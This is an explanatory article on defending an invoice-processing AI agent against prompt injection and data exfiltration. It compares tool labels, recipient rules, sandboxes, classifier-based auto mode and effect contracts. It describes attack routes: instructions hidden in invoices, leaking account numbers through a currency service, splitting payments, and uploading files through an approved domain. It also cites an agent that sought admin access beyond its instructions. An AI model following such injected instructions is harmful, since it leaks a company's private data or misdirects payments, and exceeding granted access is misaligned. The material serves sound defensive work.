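Suppose a small company's agent reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with the company's ledger, converts foreign currencies and saves a draft payment list for an accountant. Its developer fills in 16 values:

| Tool | Effect | Untrusted text | Private data | Sends outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice_inbox` | Read | Yes | Yes | No |
| `query_ledger` | Read | No | Yes | No |
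| `convert_currency` | Read | No | No | No |
| `save_draft` (local) | Reversible change | No | No | No |

Anyone who knows the inbox's address can write to it, and the invoices contain prices and bank details, so *U* and *P* are both "yes". But all four "sends outside" values are "no", so *S* is "no" and the agent doesn't have the trifecta. Those four values are enough to rule it out, so the developer could have left the other 12 blank. An attacker might still use an invoice to trick the agent into drafting a wrong payment, but the agent can't send the attacker the ledger.

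The effect field shows whether untrusted text could lead to an irreversible change. Here it couldn't, because `save_draft` is the only tool that changes anything, and the accountant can delete a draft.

Now suppose the developer doesn't know whether `convert_currency` uses a table on the company's computer or an online service. *S* becomes "unknown", and so does the answer. The program can still tell the developer exactly what is missing: the "sends outside" value for `convert_currency`. In general, it can choose which values to request as follows:

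1. If every tool has "no" for some condition, report that the agent doesn't have the trifecta.
2. If all three conditions have at least one "yes", report that it does.
3. Otherwise, take the conditions that have no "yes", pick the one with the fewest unknown values, and request those.
4. Repeat with the new values.

If `convert_currency` uses an online service, the service receives the amount and the currencies. An agent following an attacker's instructions could enter a bank account number as the amount. The risk is small because the number would go to the exchange-rate company, not the attacker, but the correct value is still "yes". The developer could avoid the problem by having separate software download a table of rates each morning, which would make the value "no".

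Next, the company adds `send_payment_notice`, which emails a supplier when a payment is on its way. Its effect is irreversible, and it sends data outside the company but returns neither untrusted text nor private data. All three conditions now hold, so the call needs approval. A platform that records which tools have run could limit approval to calls made after the agent has read the inbox. But this agent reads the inbox at the start of every job, so the accountant would still have to approve every notice.

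People are poor at catching the rare dangerous request among many routine ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an accountant would be with the company's money, but the accountant would still be safer with fewer prompts.

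### What the fields leave out, and the most useful extra rule

The four fields describe what a tool can do, but many of a company's requirements concern how the agent uses it:

| Missing information | Example of a requirement | Why the fields aren't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Search the ledger to check invoices, not to look up a colleague's expenses | Both searches read private data |
| Amount | Ask before announcing a payment above $10,000 | The values are the same for $10 and $100,000 |
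| Order | Check the ledger before drafting a payment | No field records what happened earlier |
| Recipient | Send each notice only to the supplier concerned | "Sends outside" covers suppliers and strangers alike |
| Quality of work | Use the exchange rate for the invoice's date | A wrong conversion is still a read |

For a payments agent, the most useful addition would be a rule about recipients:

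```
allow send_payment_notice(invoice, to)
    if to == approved_address(supplier(invoice))
otherwise ask
```

Routine notices would then go out without a prompt, and the accountant would see a prompt only when an address isn't on file. The rule has to look up the supplier and the address in records that the agent can't change. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to replace the address on file before sending the notice.

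The same rule would be even more valuable if the company later let the agent make payments. In a common fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and sends new bank details. A rule that permits payments only to the account on file would stop the agent from paying the criminal, whereas a limit on amounts would only make each loss smaller. An attacker can also get around a limit by splitting one payment into several. Wei and Xiong show that even a fixed budget for each task fails if the attacker can start many tasks, so a single budget has to cover all the tasks together.

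The recipient rule doesn't stop a dishonest supplier whose address is already on file. The supplier could hide instructions in an invoice telling the agent to include a competitor's prices in the notice. The company could prevent most leaks of this kind with a fixed template that contains only the invoice number, the amount and the date.

### Tests of a similar set of labels

SEAgent, a research system, uses labels much like the four fields. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each tool five labels: whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is trusted; and whether its output is personal. They then wrote four short policies, one of which blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes after the agent has read unfiltered external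 content.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, 39.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAgent. Nor did any succeed on a second benchmark with 80 tools. SEAgent raised only two false alarms in a set of ordinary tasks, both when an agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which counted as unfiltered, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The share of correct tool calls rose by about four percentage points on tasks with one tool and on tasks with three or more, but fell from 79 to 71 per cent on tasks with two.

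These results show that a few labels per tool can stop many attacks when the labels are right. But Ji and colleagues assumed the tools came from a trusted source, and AgentDojo has become an easy test. SEAgent also has no label for sending data outside, so its policy against stealing data by email names the `send_email` tool. A company that added a tool for posting to a website would need another policy, whereas a check based on the "sends outside" field would cover the new tool.

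### The effect of patchy coverage

An agent often uses tools from several MCP servers, and one unlabelled server can prevent a definite answer. In Afsar's random sample, 72 of 194 servers flagged every tool and the rest flagged none. If a company chose *n* servers independently from that population, the chance that all of them had flags would be (72/194)ⁿ:

| Servers | Chance that all have flags | Range from the sample's 95% confidence interval |
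|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 30–44% |
| 3 | 5% | 3–9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.2–1.6% |

A company's choices of server aren't independent of each other. It may prefer well-known servers, which flag more of their tools, or take several from the same supplier. If 60 per cent of the servers it considered had flags, the chance that all the servers it chose had them would be 22 per cent for three servers and 8 per cent for five. The chance would be higher still for a company that used only a directory with mandatory flags.

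In another way, the calculation is too optimistic, because it counts servers that use at least one of MCP's current flags. The share of servers that publish all four fields today is probably close to zero.

However, the check doesn't need every value. The median server in Afsar's sample had eight tools, so ruling out the trifecta this way for an unlabelled server would typically take eight "sends outside" values. If the server runs on the company's own computer, the company can block its network access and set all eight to "no". This doesn't work for a remote server, because every call already sends information to the server's operator. The company then has to decide whether it trusts that operator with its data.

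### A sandbox with no specification

Blocking the network can also replace the specification. Willison considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest of the three conditions to restrict without making an agent much less useful. He welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which uses fixed rules to limit the network requests that ChatGPT can make. Because the rules are fixed, an attacker can't persuade a model to make an exception, and nobody has to label any tools.

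For the original invoice agent, a sandbox would be better than the four "no" values, because it would prevent a leak even if one of those values were wrong. It could allow connections only to the inbox and the ledger. A developer whose agent never needs to send anything should therefore start with a sandbox.

The sandbox is less useful once the agent has to email suppliers, because a sandbox usually can't tell a supplier's address from a stranger's. Even a short list of permitted destinations can leave a way to leak data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited connections to approved domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own service. The security firm PromptArmor found that an attacker could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. A sandbox that lets the agent write to the ledger also won't prevent harmful changes there.

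### A model that judges each action

A company could instead write its requirements in English and have a model judge every action. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. A classifier examines each tool call and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Users can add rules in the settings for actions the classifier must never allow.

In the study of paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did. Trajectory Labs separately tested three Claude models running in auto mode with 720 attacks using outsiders' instructions hidden in content, and none succeeded.

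A model can also assess an action's purpose. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to grant full administrative control. Both grants would count as the same kind of change under the four fields, but the classifier detected that the agent was exceeding its instructions.

But a model's judgment gives no guarantee. Even after Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7 per cent of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research used to look for weaknesses in auto mode. The miss rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation. Willison also doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious software package if installing it looked like a normal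 step in running a project's tests.

A company could use both a classifier and a fixed rule. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The "private data" and "sends outside" fields would supply similar facts about tools, and the fixed rule could block the worst combinations regardless of the classifier's output.

### Full effect contracts

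Wei and Xiong propose a much more detailed specification, in which every call has an effect contract. An effect consists of an action, the thing it acts on and, where relevant, the recipients and the amount. The contract κ(*c*) lists every effect a call *c* could have, given its arguments. Before the agent starts a task, the company issues a grant *C* listing the effects the task may have. The agent may make the call only if κ(*c*) ⊆ *C* and certain other conditions hold.

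For an invoice from a supplier called Northgate, the grant might be:

*C* = { read(inbox), read(ledger), disclose(notice → Northgate) }

| Call | Effect contract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `send_payment_notice` to Northgate | disclose(notice → Northgate) | Allowed |
| `send_payment_notice` to a stranger | disclose(notice → stranger) | Refused |

Wei and Xiong prove that this check is sound if each contract includes every effect the call has and no effect can bypass the check. Any effect that occurs is then in κ(*c*), and therefore in *C*. The system can also control amounts by reserving money from a shared budget before each payment. If two agents share permission for a single payment, only the first can make it.

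Effect contracts can therefore express recipients and amounts, but they take far more work. Somebody has to write each contract as a function of the call's arguments, sign it and recheck it for every new version of the tool, and somebody has to issue a grant for each task. If a tool's author can certify only that the tool "may email anyone", that contract doesn't fit inside Northgate's grant, and the system refuses even the legitimate notice. The system also refuses any call without a contract, which at today's levels of coverage would stop most agents from working.

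Like the simpler fields, effect contracts give no protection if they are wrong, and Wei and Xiong acknowledge that the guarantee then breaks silently. They have not yet measured how the system performs in use or what it costs to run.

"Sends outside: yes" is in effect a very rough contract, and the recipient rule is a detailed one for a single argument. A developer can therefore combine the two approaches by filling in the four fields for every tool and writing a detailed contract only where the fields cause too many prompts. In the invoice agent, one of the five tools would need a detailed contract.

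### Who writes each value and how to catch a false one

A tool's author knows what the code does, but often doesn't know which data a company considers private or who can write to its inbox. The work therefore has to be shared:

| Field | Who should write it | How to catch a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The tool's author | Run the tool on a test copy of the data, compare the copy before and after, and try to undo the change |
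| Untrusted text | The author suggests a value and the company confirms it | Submit a marked message from an outside account and see whether the tool returns it |
| Private data | The company that runs the agent | Add a fake confidential record and see whether the tool returns it |
| Sends outside | The tool's author | Block the tool's network access if the value is "no" |

A language model could draft most of the values. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and people label the same 80 tools independently, then measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.00 for whether a tool acts on something local, external or physical, 0.92 for whether its output is trusted and 0.87 for whether its output is personal. It was lowest, at 0.77, for sensitivity, which the labellers graded as low, moderate or high. For example, the model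 rated a tool that opens web pages low, while people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a fraudulent site. This suggests yes-or-no questions are easier to answer consistently than graded ones. Reversibility may still cause disagreements, since a change can be easy to undo in theory but not in practice.

The company should concentrate on testing the "no" values, because a false "no" can hide a leak, while a false "yes" only causes unnecessary prompts. Tests can't prove that a value is right, because a dishonest author could write a tool that behaves differently once it is in use. "Sends outside" is the safest field to rely on because a platform can enforce it. If `convert_currency` secretly needs the internet and the platform has blocked access, the tool fails instead of leaking anything.

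Values can also become false when a tool changes. Dumbris suggests placing a gateway between agents and servers that infers labels from what tools actually do and reports any label that changes between sessions. The company should record the tool version each value describes, as Wei and Xiong require for contracts, and treat the values as unknown after an update.

Blocking a tool's network access may not prevent a later leak. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and opening such a message could load an image from an outside website. The request for that image could carry private data. The accountant's drafts pose the same risk if the program that displays them loads images from the internet, so `save_draft` should save plain text. The company also has to check any other agent that can read the drafts, because an agent that can send email could pass on what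 the invoice agent saved.
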